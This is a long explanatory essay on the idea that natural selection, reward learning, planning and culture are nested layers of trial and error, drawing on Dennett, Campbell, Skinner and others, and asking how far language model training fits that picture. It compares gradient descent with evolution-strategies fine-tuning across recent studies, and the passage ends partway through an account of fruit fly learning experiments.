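# Natural selection, learning, planning and culture as nested layers of trial and error, and how far AI training fits the picture

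## What does it mean to say that evolution, learning, planning and culture are layers of one process?

Generate and test is a way of improving something without knowing in advance which changes would improve it. Variants appear and are tested against a criterion, and those that pass become the starting point for the next round. Trying unlabelled keys in a door is one example, and on the usual account, evolution by natural selection is another. An old line of thought in philosophy and psychology holds that trial-and-error learning, planning and culture also work this way. It also holds that all four are layers of a single process, each produced by the layer beneath it and faster than that layer.

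In trial and error, keeping the successes matters as much as trying things. A lock with four ten-digit dials can take 10,000 attempts if it gives no sign until the full combination is right. If each dial clicks on reaching its own digit, 40 attempts are enough, because a person can leave a correct dial alone while turning the next. Variation is blind when the variants that appear do not depend on which ones would succeed. Blind variation can still be uneven. Some genetic mutations are far more common than others, but a mutation does not become more likely because it would help.

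The best-known version of the layered picture is the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test, which has four floors with a different kind of creature on each. He presented it in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and again, a little more cautiously, in *Kinds of Minds* (1996). He introduced it as "outrageously oversimplified" but thought the simplification worthwhile for a view of the whole. *Kinds of Minds* adds that the floors almost certainly do not match distinct periods in evolutionary history, since different lineages took the steps in uneven and overlapping ways.

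### The four creatures

Darwinian creatures make up the lowest layer. Inheritance fixes their behaviour, so it improves only across generations. Mutation and the shuffling of genes produce organisms that differ a little. Some die early, and those that breed pass on their genes. Each trial lasts a lifetime, and an organism that fails dies, or at least leaves no descendants, without learning anything from the failure.

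The next floor needs behaviour that can change during a life. On Dennett's account, this gives an animal no advantage over one with a single fixed response unless it can also favour the responses that work best. Skinnerian creatures (after B. F. Skinner, the American behaviourist who trained pigeons with food) can do this because they are born with reinforcers, signals such as sweetness or pain that raise or lower the chance of repeating whatever the animal has just done. The variants are now actions rather than whole organisms. Reinforcers test them, and the animal keeps the result as a changed habit. Each round takes minutes or days, and a mistake can hurt or kill the animal.

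Those inborn signals make the second floor a layer on top of the first, not just another example of the same procedure. An animal that found injury rewarding and food unpleasant would leave few descendants, so the animals alive today mostly inherit signals that favor survival and reproduction. Natural selection, a slow outer loop, has set the criterion that learning, a faster inner loop, applies many times a day. This arrangement accounts for much of the picture's interest and also much of its trouble, since the inner test can diverge from the outer one it stands in for.

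Dennett remarks that Skinnerian learning is fine as long as one of the early errors does not kill the learner. Popperian creatures screen their options before acting. They are named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who wrote that this refinement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The animal generates various possible actions, tests them against an internal model of the world, and performs one that survives the test. This can take seconds, and if the model is right, a bad idea wastes only the effort of having it. Dennett stresses that the model must contain a good deal of true information about the world, because otherwise consulting it would be no better than tossing a coin.

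The information can take forms other than a miniature world, and a perfect replica would reproduce the injuries too. A flight simulator lets pilots crash safely, but a book explaining what happens in each emergency would also help them, if less well. An animal can also inherit the information instead of gathering it. Babies, for example, inherit a filter that makes them hang back from a sheet of strong glass over a drop, even when they have only just learned to crawl, have never had a fall, and their mother is beckoning from the other side.

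In Dennett's account, Gregorian creatures take tools, most importantly words, from their culture into their own inner models, where the tools help them both come up with candidates and judge them. They are named after the British psychologist Richard Gregory, who observed that a pair of scissors is both a result of intelligence and a source of it, since whoever receives a pair can do at once what they would otherwise have had to work out. The varying and testing behind a tool may have taken centuries and involved thousands of people, but whoever inherits it gets the result in minutes, after others have already suffered most of the failures. *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* adds science as a further step, in which people use generate and test on purpose and make their mistakes in public so that others will help correct them.

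Dennett (2019), replying to a critic, conceded that he had said too little about how evolution got from one floor to the next, and offered a sketch rather than a full theory.

Dennett's categories could be exclusive, so that a dog that learns from reward is no longer a Darwinian creature, or nested, so that it is both Darwinian and Skinnerian. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, thinks Dennett mostly wrote as if they were exclusive, though perhaps not always. The wording of *Kinds of Minds* suggests nested categories, at least in places. It calls Skinnerian creatures a "subset" of Darwinian ones and Gregorian creatures a "sub-sub-subset", and it counts human beings as Darwinian, Skinnerian and Popperian all at once. Godfrey-Smith prefers nested categories for his own purposes, and they are the better choice generally, because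 a dog that learns from reward still has its inherited reflexes and still belongs to an evolving population. "Merely" then marks the limit of an animal's abilities, so a merely Skinnerian animal learns from reward but never previews an act. Whether every animal with a higher ability also has all the lower ones is a question for experiments.

### One poisonous berry

The layers are easier to compare on a single problem, such as how animals come to avoid a bitter, poisonous berry.

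| Creature | What varies | What does the testing | What stays | Time needed | Price of a failed trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Inherited taste for bitter fruit | The poison | Genes of the survivors | Many generations | A life |
| Skinnerian | What the animal eats | Its own sickness | A learned aversion | Hours | An illness, sometimes a life |
| Popperian | Meals the animal considers | Its model of what the fruit does | A decision | Seconds | A little effort, if the model is right |
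| Gregorian | Practices and sayings about food | The experience of many people | A warning that anyone can repeat | Generations to build up, seconds to pass on | Almost nothing for the listener |

Some arithmetic shows how slow the first row is. Suppose that a tenth of the animals inherit a dislike of bitterness, that offspring have the same taste as their parents, that the dislike costs nothing, and that the berry kills a tenth of the other animals before they breed. A standard equation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* sets out, gives the share of a type in the next generation:

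p′ = p · w / w̄

Here p is the type's present share of the population, w is its fitness (roughly, its rate of survival and reproduction) and w̄ is the population's average fitness. The cautious animals have p = 0.1 and w = 1, and the others have a fitness of 0.9, so the average is 0.91. After one generation the cautious share rises from 10% to about 11%. It takes 42 generations to reach 90%, and animals are poisoned in every one of them.

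A rat can learn to avoid a food after one bad meal. Experimenters have given rats an unfamiliar food and then injected them with a drug that made them vomit, and the rats afterwards strongly avoided anything that looked and smelled like that food. The food was harmless, so the rats had drawn the wrong lesson, but with real berries it would usually be the right one. The case also shows that the boundaries between floors can be unclear. Learning from the first illness looks Skinnerian, which is how the table classifies it. But Dennett discusses the case under Popperian creatures, because the acquired disgust later rules out a meal before the animal has touched it. Godfrey-Smith, writing about similar behaviour in nematode worms, raises a third possibility, that the animal may simply link a taste with a feeling of unease, without any trial and error.

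A clearer Popperian case is an animal that has never tasted the berry but has seen beetles die on the split fruit. If it can use what it saw to predict what eating a berry would do, it can reject the fruit without first getting sick. An animal that knows nothing relevant about the fruit can't do this, however good it is at imagining.

A child can also learn from being told "don't eat the red ones". Someone was once harmed by eating them, and quite possibly died. Such a death would contribute little to a Darwinian or Skinnerian process, because one death barely changes a population's genes and the victim can't learn from it. Witnesses can learn from it, even without language. The American psychologist Donald Campbell, whose work Cziko (1995) discusses in detail in *Without Miracles*, pointed to apes that shrink from dismembered ape bodies and avoid the places where they found them.

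### Where the idea came from

Campbell had laid out the layered picture by 1960, and gave it its fullest form in a 1974 essay that also introduced the name "evolutionary epistemology" for the study of knowledge along these lines. He was not the first to see the likeness, and he sought out earlier writers who had. Cziko quotes eight of them, from the 1860s to the early twentieth century. William James wrote in 1880 that brilliant and absurd hypotheses come into a mind in the same way, and that the world outside then keeps some and destroys others. A year later the French writer Paul Souriau argued that an inventor knows what conditions the solution must meet but not which train of thought leads there, and so can only begin at random. None of the eight had much evidence. The idea largely disappeared for decades after behaviourism made talk of unobservable mental processes unpopular in the early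 twentieth century.

Campbell added a three-part claim about how the layers fit together. First, every real gain in knowledge, and every improvement in the fit between an organism and its surroundings, comes from blind variation and the retention of what worked. Second, organisms have many shortcuts that spare them the full process, but that process produced the shortcuts in the first place. Third, each shortcut contains its own round of blind variation and retention, carried out on a substitute that takes less effort or risk than the real thing.

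Cziko explains the last part with the example of a blind man looking for the way out of a strange house. If he has only his hands, he must feel his way along the walls and may fall down the stairs. A long cane lets him make the same search at less risk. A device that turned distance into the pitch of a tone would let him search the room without moving, which would be rather like sight. He never knows beforehand where the door is, but with each better tool a wrong guess is less likely to hurt him. Campbell used the term "vicarious selector" for an internal test that replaces selection by the outside world. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Epistemology* describes his hierarchy as nested because a selector, once retained, can itself undergo variation and selection by another selector at a higher level.

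Campbell's hierarchy has more levels than Dennett's four. Cziko counts eleven, running from genetic adaptation through problem solving without memory, echolocation and vision, habit, instinct, thought with the problem in view, thought from memory, imitation, language and the accumulation of culture to science. Some of the extra levels are hard to fit into Dennett's scheme. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, is at the second level, problem solving without memory. It swims straight while conditions are improving, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction when they stop. This is trial and error within a lifetime, which is more than a purely Darwinian creature should manage. But the bacterium retains nothing from it and is just as likely to head the same bad way again, so it does less than a Skinnerian creature.

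Popper reached a similar view through the philosophy of science. He described the growth of knowledge as conjectures and refutations, in which scientists propose theories and tests eliminate the false ones. Skinner, who came to the idea from laboratory work, compared new behaviour to mutations in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), with reinforcement keeping or discarding behaviours as natural selection keeps or discards mutations. *Selection by Consequences* (1981) made this a general theory with three levels: natural selection (studied by biology), learning by reinforcement (psychology) and the evolution of cultures (anthropology). Skinner's *Upon Further Reflection* notes that only learning runs fast enough for anyone to watch it from moment to moment. His *Recent Issues* argues that learning exists because it partly makes up for a limit of natural selection, which prepares an organism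 only for a future that resembles the past. The abstract of a 1984 reprint of *Selection by Consequences* adds that a species that learns quickly has less need of inherited behaviour, so learning can replace what evolution supplied as well as add to it.

Dennett's scheme, unlike Skinner's, gives planning its own level. Dennett described the scheme as an elaboration of his 1975 paper "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away". The law of effect is the psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that animals repeat actions that turned out well and drop the others. By Godfrey-Smith's summary, the paper argues that whenever something becomes better adapted, on any timescale, a generate-and-test process must ultimately be responsible. This is a much stronger claim than saying that the four processes resemble one another, and it needs its own defence. Twenty years after the paper, Dennett wrote that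 he had recently found a similar sequence in a 1973 book by Konrad Lorenz, the Austrian student of animal behaviour.

Skinner described three layers, Dennett four or five and Campbell about eleven. The number seems to depend on how finely each author divides the process. In all three accounts, each layer works by trial and error, and each faster process depends on a slower one that set it up.

### The stages of AI training, and a tempting match

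Skinner wrote in the abstract of his 1981 paper that selection by consequences occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things". Those machines now include large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots and agents. Engineers make these models in stages that can be compared with the tower.

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. What the calculation does depends on its weights. These are numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which training adjusts and which stay fixed in ordinary use. The basic method of adjustment is gradient descent. A program measures the model's error on some examples, works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

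new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Pretraining applies this method to an enormous body of mostly human text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment, and the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next. A probability of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. Pretraining repeats the adjustment over trillions of words, after which a network that began with random weights can write prose and computer code.

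Reinforcement fine-tuning comes afterwards. The model produces whole answers or sequences of actions, which are scored by a person, a second model trained on people's judgements, or an automatic check, such as whether a program runs correctly. Training then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

In-context learning happens while a model is being used and doesn't change its weights. If a user types in a few invented words with their translations, followed by a sentence that contains them, the model will often translate the sentence correctly, although the words never appeared in its training data. This improvement depends on the text in the input and disappears when that text is removed. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps become part of the input for what they write next.

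Tool use extends this beyond the model. The model writes a command, for example to search the web, run a program or open a file of notes. The surrounding software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input.

The four stages seem to match the four levels of the tower. Pretraining would be the Darwinian level, since it is slow and expensive, ends before anyone uses the model, and supplies everything the model starts out with. Reinforcement fine-tuning would be Skinnerian, because the model tries things and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In-context learning, particularly with written-out reasoning, would be Popperian, because a candidate answer can be tested and rejected in writing before anyone acts on it. Tool use would be Gregorian, because the model uses search engines and programs that other people built. The order also matches, and the speeds roughly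 do, from months for pretraining to seconds for reasoning.

The match would be more than a likeness only if each pair agreed on the points in the berry table: what varies, what does the testing, what stays, how long it takes and what is lost when a trial fails. In 1996 Dennett had already placed neural networks on the second floor of his tower, with Skinner's pigeons. He was thinking of the small networks of that time, which began with more or less random connections and changed them through a history of reinforcement.

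## Is every layer really a case of generate and test?

Neural networks belong in the same layer as Skinner's pigeons only if adjusting a network's connections is a kind of trial and error. In his 1975 paper on the law of effect, Dennett gave a general reason to think that it must be.

The argument starts from the rule that a theory of intelligence must not take intelligence for granted. If a psychologist says that a chess player finds good moves because some part of the player's mind recognises them, that part's ability needs explaining as much as the player's did. The next premise is that natural selection satisfies the rule. Mutations happen, some organisms die and others breed, and the result is wings and eyes, although nothing in the process understood flight or sight. Dennett concluded that something like natural selection must also happen inside any creature that learns, with an inner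 source of candidates and an inner test.

The conclusion also needs the premise that no other process could produce complex adaptation. Cziko's chapter *Universal Selection Theory* takes this premise from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who argued that cumulative blind variation and selection is the only explanation now available that could account for such adaptation even in principle. The philosopher Rosenberg (2012), in *How Jerry Fodor slid down the slippery slope to Anti-Darwinism*, goes further and calls natural selection the only physically possible process that builds systems with apparent purposes.

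Even with that premise, the argument has a gap. If natural selection is the only process that can produce competence where there was none, it could still have produced a learner that improves by some means other than trial and error. Engineers developed pocket calculators through years of trial and error, but a calculator doesn't add two numbers by trying out answers. Dennett's premises support the claim that blind trial and error ultimately produced every process that improves anything. But the tower's four floors are supposed to be cases of one procedure, and that requires a different claim, that every such process itself works by trial and error.

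Campbell held both, since he thought that blind trials had produced every shortcut to knowledge and also went on inside each one. After he died in 1996, the psychologist Mark Bickhard completed their long joint defence of the idea. *Variations in Variation and Selection* (Bickhard and Campbell, 2003) argues by elimination. If a process regularly meets a requirement that nothing forces it to meet, as the colour of desert mice regularly matches the sand, the explanation must be selection, luck or prior guidance. But reliable guidance is itself a good fit that needs explaining, so it must come from luck or earlier selection. Luck can explain one success but hardly ever a regular run of them, which leaves selection.

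This is a good argument about origins. It gives no reason to think that a guided process has any trial and error inside it.

Bickhard and Campbell also apply the idea outside biology. Molecules in a solution move about at random until some land on a crystal in a position that holds them. Loose gravel collects at the side of a road because passing tyres keep knocking it about everywhere else. If these are cases of variation and selection, then learning and culture very probably are too, but we then learn little about how they work from classifying them this way. Moving to the roadside doesn't improve a stone or give the next round of trials anything to build on.

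### Selection and instruction

The claim about operation is only interesting if some process could fail it. Biologists have a useful contrast here, between selective and instructive processes. In a selective process the variants come first, without regard to which of them will succeed, and a test then decides which stay. In an instructive process the incoming signal itself determines the change, so there is no pool of variants to choose from. With x for the present state of whatever is improving:

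selective: next x = whichever of x, x + e₁, x + e₂, … passes the test, where the e's are blind variations

instructive: next x = x + F(x, s), where s is the signal and F is a fixed rule

In the instructive case, someone who knew the state, the signal and the rule could predict the change before the process tried anything.

In immunology, a selective theory replaced an instructive one. In the early twentieth century Karl Landsteiner found that animals produce antibodies even against artificial substances that none of their ancestors can have met, so they could hardly have inherited a separate recipe for each one. The instructive theory, proposed in 1930 and later developed by the chemist Linus Pauling, held that the foreign substance acts as a template and gives the antibody its shape. In the selective theory of Niels Jerne and Macfarlane Burnet, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies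 in advance, and those that happen to fit the invader multiply. *From Providence Through Instruction to Selection*, another chapter of Cziko's book, finds that theories of the origin of species also moved from instruction to selection, and raises the possibility that theories of learning will do the same. People tend to think of an instructive theory first because it has only one step.

That record is a reason to be suspicious of instructive theories of learning, but it can't prove them wrong. At least one very common kind of learning does look instructive.

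### Learning without trials

Pavlov's dogs regularly heard a bell before food arrived, and came to respond to the bell as they did to food. This is called classical conditioning, and it is widespread among animals. Godfrey-Smith argues that it isn't trial and error, and describes how little machinery it needs.

Under Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, the link between two neurons grows stronger when they fire together. In an example with invented numbers, neuron C fires whenever its input reaches 1. Neuron A responds to food and gives C an input of 1, enough to make it fire. Neuron B responds to a bell and gives C only 0.2. When the bell and the food come together, A makes C fire while B is also firing, and B's link to C grows by 0.2. After four pairings, B's input to C reaches 1, and the bell alone makes C fire.

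The circuit involves no trial and error, because no rival links compete for survival and nothing registers whether C's firing helped the animal. Godfrey-Smith points out that an animal unable to tell good outcomes from bad could still learn in this way that one event follows another. He says only that such learning lacks a trial-and-error character, but it exactly meets the definition of an instructive process.

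The biologist Björn Brembs has questioned how clear the line is between conditioning and learning by reward. An animal that presses a lever and gets food might learn only that the experience of pressing predicts food, just as a bell does. Godfrey-Smith replies that this prediction would never make the animal press again. An animal capable only of conditioning would have to wait until the lever happened to go down, and could then expect food. Something has to make the animal repeat the action, and that requires a way to register the action's consequences.

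Real conditioning is often more elaborate than the circuit. In one experiment that Godfrey-Smith describes, rats drank a sweet mixture of orange and lime, and later drank lime alone, either sweetened or unsweetened. The rats given unsweetened lime then preferred orange more strongly than the others did, as if they had worked out that the orange must have supplied the sugar. Simple Hebbian links can't explain this, because the rats' liking for orange changed when they weren't tasting orange. Even so, making a more sophisticated inference from evidence is not the same as searching among variants.

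Natural selection presumably produced Hebbian links and determined what the animal does when C fires. Dennett can therefore still claim that learning originated through generate and test, but his claim that it also operates that way fails for simple conditioning.

### A flaw that Darwin and Skinner might share

Learning by reward fits the selective pattern much better, since actions vary and rewards determine which ones are repeated. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini accepted the likeness between Darwin's theory and Skinner's, and used it to argue against both. *What Darwin Got Wrong* treats each theory as a black box. Darwin's takes the mix of traits in a population and facts about the environment as inputs, and its output is the mix in the next generation. Skinner's takes an animal's repertoire of behaviour and its history of reinforcement,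 and its output is the animal's later repertoire.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini thought that the theory of natural selection and Skinner's theory of learning have the same flaw. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, and the two traits always occurred together in ancestors, so a record of which animals survived can't show which one mattered. A human breeder could intend to select for one of them, but nature has no intentions, and they held that no general law of selection settles the matter either.

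But Darwin meant natural selection as an account of history, not as a law. It competed with the view that God had created organisms with their present traits and the view that organisms had always had them. On Darwin's account, living things have the heritable traits that helped their ancestors to pass on those same traits more successfully than rival variants did. When two traits are linked, biologists can investigate which one helped in that particular case. Similarly, if a pigeon has earned food by pecking at a red triangle, an experimenter can show it a red square and a green triangle to find out whether it learned about the colour or the shape. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini were right that a history of selection doesn't identify the cause by itself, but it doesn't follow that there was no selection.

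### Guesses with knowledge behind them

The most familiar objection to Campbell is that not every first attempt is an accident. A pigeon may first peck at a lever by accident, but a doctor rarely makes a first diagnosis that way. In *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, the cognitive scientist Heintz (2018) applies this objection to scientific discovery, where Campbell's view ought to be strongest.

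People's abilities, their period and the state of knowledge limit which ideas can occur to them. Heintz, drawing on the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, notes that these limits don't by themselves rule out blind variation, because variation can be uneven and still blind. His objection is that what makes a scientific idea succeed also helps to produce it. Newton invented calculus to solve problems in mechanics, and its usefulness there was a large part of why it succeeded. More generally, scientists and their audience have similar minds and training, so the knowledge that leads one person to an idea also makes it intelligible and relevant to the others.

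Guidance can make a search much shorter. Suppose a problem has 100 possible answers and only one is right. Someone who tries them in random order, without repeats, will need 50.5 attempts on average. If people actually average 5.5, they are doing as well as a random search through ten answers, so something had ruled out the other ninety before they began. Blind variation might describe the search through the last ten, but it doesn't describe how the other ninety were ruled out.

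Campbell replied that the guidance came from earlier blind trials, whether in the person's own past, in the history of the culture or in evolution. Heintz accepts this for evolved abilities, but points out that people also rely on learned knowledge, and that learning is probably not a process of blind variation. Campbell also said that the guided search still contains blind trials of its own. Heintz considers this an empirical claim about human thinking that has found little support in cognitive psychology.

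The reply does protect the claim about origins, but it makes the claim very hard to test. Whenever a critic produces an informed guess, the defender can move the blind trials to an earlier stage, and no observation of the guess itself could count against that. Particular cases can still be investigated by asking how somebody came by the knowledge that guided a guess. If the answer is classical conditioning, that stage wasn't blind either, and the defender has to go back further. The last stage to go back to is natural selection, and by then the claim is only that evolution produced the first learners, which hardly anyone who accepts evolution would deny.

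The claim about operation could be shown to be false. A psychologist can ask people to think aloud, record the candidates they consider, and check whether good ones turn up more often than they would in an uninformed search. Good candidates very likely do turn up more often in any field where experts outperform beginners at the first attempt.

### Ideas that people rebuild

Culture poses a problem for the other half of the formula, selective retention. Natural selection can accumulate small improvements because offspring closely resemble their parents, but ideas seldom pass between people so faithfully. According to Heintz, scientists rarely even try to copy ideas exactly; they interpret what they read, apply it to their own problems and explain it differently to others.

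Heintz argues that ideas can stay recognisable even if every transmission changes them, because the changes sometimes converge. People with similar minds and a similar education tend to reconstruct similar things from an imperfect version of an idea. For example, someone who hears a well-known proverb with one word wrong will probably repeat it with the right word. If people simply copied what they heard, the mistake would pass to the next person, and only selection could remove it. Reconstruction repairs it in one step, without any rival versions of the proverb.

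This means that an idea's survival over generations is not by itself evidence of copying and selection. Selection still happens in culture, since experiments eliminate hypotheses and most published ideas find few readers. Heintz wants to keep Campbell's approach of treating ideas as a population and asking why some spread while others disappear, but he drops the assumption that the answer must always be blind variation followed by selective retention. In the cultural layer, people most likely select some ideas and repair or rebuild many others as they pass them on.

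### Gradient descent

Researchers have to infer the process in brains and cultures from its results, but they know how gradient descent works because people wrote the procedure. The slope of the error on the current examples, called the gradient, determines the change to every weight. The initial weights and usually the order of the examples are random. But the procedure trains only one network and never compares two versions of it to keep the better one, so gradient descent is instructive rather than selective.

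The advantage over trial and error grows with the number of weights. Think of a change to a network as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each weight. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The squares of any arrow's cosines with the n axes of the space add up to 1. For a random arrow no axis is special, so each square averages 1/n. Since the gradient's direction can serve as one of the axes, the cosine between a random change and the gradient has a typical size of about

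1/√n

For a network with a billion weights, the cosine between a random direction and the gradient is typically about 0.00003. A small random step therefore typically changes the error by only 0.003% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half of all random steps make the error worse. Even the best of a million random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.00015. Gradient descent finds the steepest direction with roughly the computation needed to run the network three times on the same examples.

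Trial and error can nonetheless follow the same path on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a very simple kind of artificial evolution. The procedure adds a small random number to every weight of a single network, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the error has not risen, it keeps the new weights. Otherwise it goes back to the old ones and tries again. The steps it keeps all go slightly downhill, while their sideways parts point in every direction and cancel out over many runs. For very small mutations, the average is a step straight down the slope:

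average change per step = −(σ / √(2π)) · g / |g|

Here g is the gradient of the error, |g| is its length, and σ is the typical size of the mutation to one weight. In a second version, the procedure sometimes accepts a worse network, with probability e^(−βΔE), where ΔE is the rise in error. The average step is then −(βσ²/2) · g, which is ordinary gradient descent with step size βσ²/2.

The equivalence is exact only as the mutations shrink towards zero and only for the average over independent runs from the same starting point, though simulations came close to it with mutations of ordinary size. It doesn't require a population, and it doesn't extend to more complicated schemes in which networks interact or mutations alter the network's structure. The averaging matters a great deal because, by the same equations, a single run of a network with a billion weights moves about 56,000 times as far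 sideways as downhill at each step when the procedure accepts only changes that do not raise the error.

So a selective process and an instructive one can have the same average path and still differ in how they take each step. A good result that selection could have produced is therefore only weak evidence that selection produced it.

### Fine-tuning language models by random mutation

All that sideways movement would seem to rule out random mutation for large language models, and most researchers assumed that it did. In 2025 a method called evolution strategies turned out to work surprisingly well. It makes a number of copies of the model, adds a different small random change to all the weights of each, and scores every copy on the task. It then discards the copies and changes the original by a weighted average of the random changes:

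change to the weights = (α / N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

N is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, and α sets the size of the step. Zᵢ is copy i's score relative to the average, in standard deviations, so it is negative for below-average copies.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies at each step. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more for far smaller networks. The main task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The method raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 7 billion weights from 31.2% to 66.8%. With the same number of evaluations, two common reinforcement learning methods, which use gradients, raised it to between 52.8% and 55.1%.

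Later comparisons were less one-sided. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tried four tasks on two small models and found GRPO, one of those two reinforcement methods, ahead in seven of eight comparisons, usually by three or four percentage points. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies ahead on all four of their tasks when they allowed 300 steps. All three groups used Countdown:

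| Study | Model | Evolution strategies, % correct | GRPO, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3 | 13.9–14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8 | 13.0–14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama-3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6 | 74.5 |

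The two studies that share models disagree mainly about GRPO. On the Llama model, their results for evolution strategies are almost the same, but GRPO scores more than twice as high in one study as in the other. The original margin between the two methods was probably due in good part to how well each group had set up GRPO. The finding that evolution strategies come close to gradient-based training seems secure.

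They get there by a very different route. In the experiments by Hoy and colleagues, the total change to the weights was 87 to 107 times as long as GRPO's and nearly at right angles to it. Almost all of that change was undirected. With d weights and N copies, a random walk would end up about √(α²dT/N) from its starting point after T steps. For the study's settings (α = 0.00075, about 4 billion weights, 100 steps and 30 copies), the formula gives about 87, and the measured distance was 87.28. After 400 steps, both were 173.

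The aimless part can damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues kept training one model on Countdown after its score had levelled off, and its accuracy on an older test of common sense kept falling, to about 10% below its best. GRPO caused no such decline. In a similar result from Hoy and colleagues, general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% after training on four tasks in a row, but instruction following improved slightly.

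In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compared each copy with the model it came from. Early in training, some copies were better than the original. Later, all 30 were usually worse, yet the original kept improving. Suppose the original scores 80 and two copies score 70 and 74. Both changes did harm, but the formula compares each copy with their average of 72, so it moves the original towards the change that gave 74 and directly away from the change that gave 70. Random changes to billions of weights all have nearly the same length, so they do roughly the same harm. The remaining differences between the scores show which directions are better.

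Natural selection can't do this, because if every mutant in a population is less fit than its unmutated relatives, selection removes the mutants and the population stays as it was. Dailey and colleagues also tried a method closer to selection, which took a small step towards the best of the 30 copies and ignored the rest. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. Their analysis suggests that the difference comes from movement in irrelevant directions. For a model with 7 billion weights, even the average over 30 copies moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for each unit in a useful direction. On a simple slope, picking the single best copy would make that ratio two to three times worse.

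Evolution strategies are therefore only partly selective. The changes are blind and a test scores them, but no variant survives, and low-scoring variants contribute as much information as high-scoring ones. The result is a rough estimate of the gradient. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues proved in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) that the update approaches the true gradient as the number of weights grows, if the changes are small enough. They also trained a small language model from scratch this way, with up to 1,048,576 variants per step. Its prediction error was 3.40 bits per byte of text, against 3.58 for a model trained by gradient descent, but the two networks had different designs, so the comparison isn't purely between training methods. Training from scratch took very large populations, whereas fine-tuning can work with 30 variants.

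Pretraining accounts for much of that difference, and it also makes literal generate and test possible. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 5,000 random changes to a pretrained model, tested each resulting model once, kept the best 50 and let them vote on every answer, without using gradients or a second round. With equal computation for training, this mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning and evolution strategies, though some of the gain came from better formatting of answers, and running 50 models takes 50 times as much computation per answer. The method depends on good variants being common near the starting model. They are common around large pretrained models, though each is better at some tasks and worse at others, but so rare around small or untrained models that random guessing has almost no chance of finding one.

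In Campbell's hierarchy, blind trials are at the bottom and build the shortcuts that later make knowledge easier to acquire. Gan and Isola's experiment reverses this order, because blind trials could succeed only after gradient descent had trained the model. A defender of Campbell could answer that people discovered gradient descent by trial and error. That may well be true, but like the reply about informed guesses, it is about the method's origin and doesn't explain how the method works.

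## When does it pay to add a faster layer?

Natural selection produced animals that learn. But an animal with a good inherited response avoids the mistakes a learner makes, and can put the resources a learner needs for its brain into growth or offspring. Learning should therefore evolve only where its benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and the same is true of copying others.

### The price of finding out

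Suppose that one behaviour suits the present environment and is worth b to any animal that performs it. An animal with a fixed response is right a fraction s of the time, so it earns bs on average. A learner always finds the right behaviour but pays c to find it. Learning does better when

b − c > bs

With b = 1 and c = 0.3, learning does better than a fixed response that is right less than 70% of the time. The chapter *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information* counts injury, sickness and predator attacks among the costs of trial and error, along with the time and energy an animal could have spent on something else.

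The fixed response is right more often when the environment changes slowly compared with how fast natural selection can follow. In the poisonous berry example, a cautious taste took 42 generations to spread through most of the population. If such berries come and go every few thousand generations, nearly all the animals have the right taste nearly all the time, but if they come and go every ten, the inherited taste never catches up.

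Experience can also mislead. If what an animal learns is right only a fraction r of the time, the condition becomes

rb − c > sb

Suppose a fixed response is right 60% of the time and so scores 0.6. If learning lowers the score by c = 0.3, a perfect learner scores 0.7 and beats the fixed response, but a learner who is right 85% of the time scores only 0.55 and loses. An unpredictable world therefore doesn't automatically favour learning. If today's experience doesn't help predict tomorrow, the learner does no better than chance and still loses c. The same inequality applies to planning, where r is the accuracy of the animal's internal model and c is the time and energy it spends using that model.

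### Breeding flies that learn

Fruit flies can produce a new generation in two weeks, so biologists can watch their ability to learn evolve. Kawecki's *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* describes an experiment in which he and Frederic Mery offered flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple. One contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. Three hours later the experimenters gave the flies fresh orange and pineapple sites without quinine, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had been free of quinine earlier. They alternated that flavour between generations, so an inherited preference for orange helped only half the time, but a fly could always choose correctly by remembering which flavour had been bitter.

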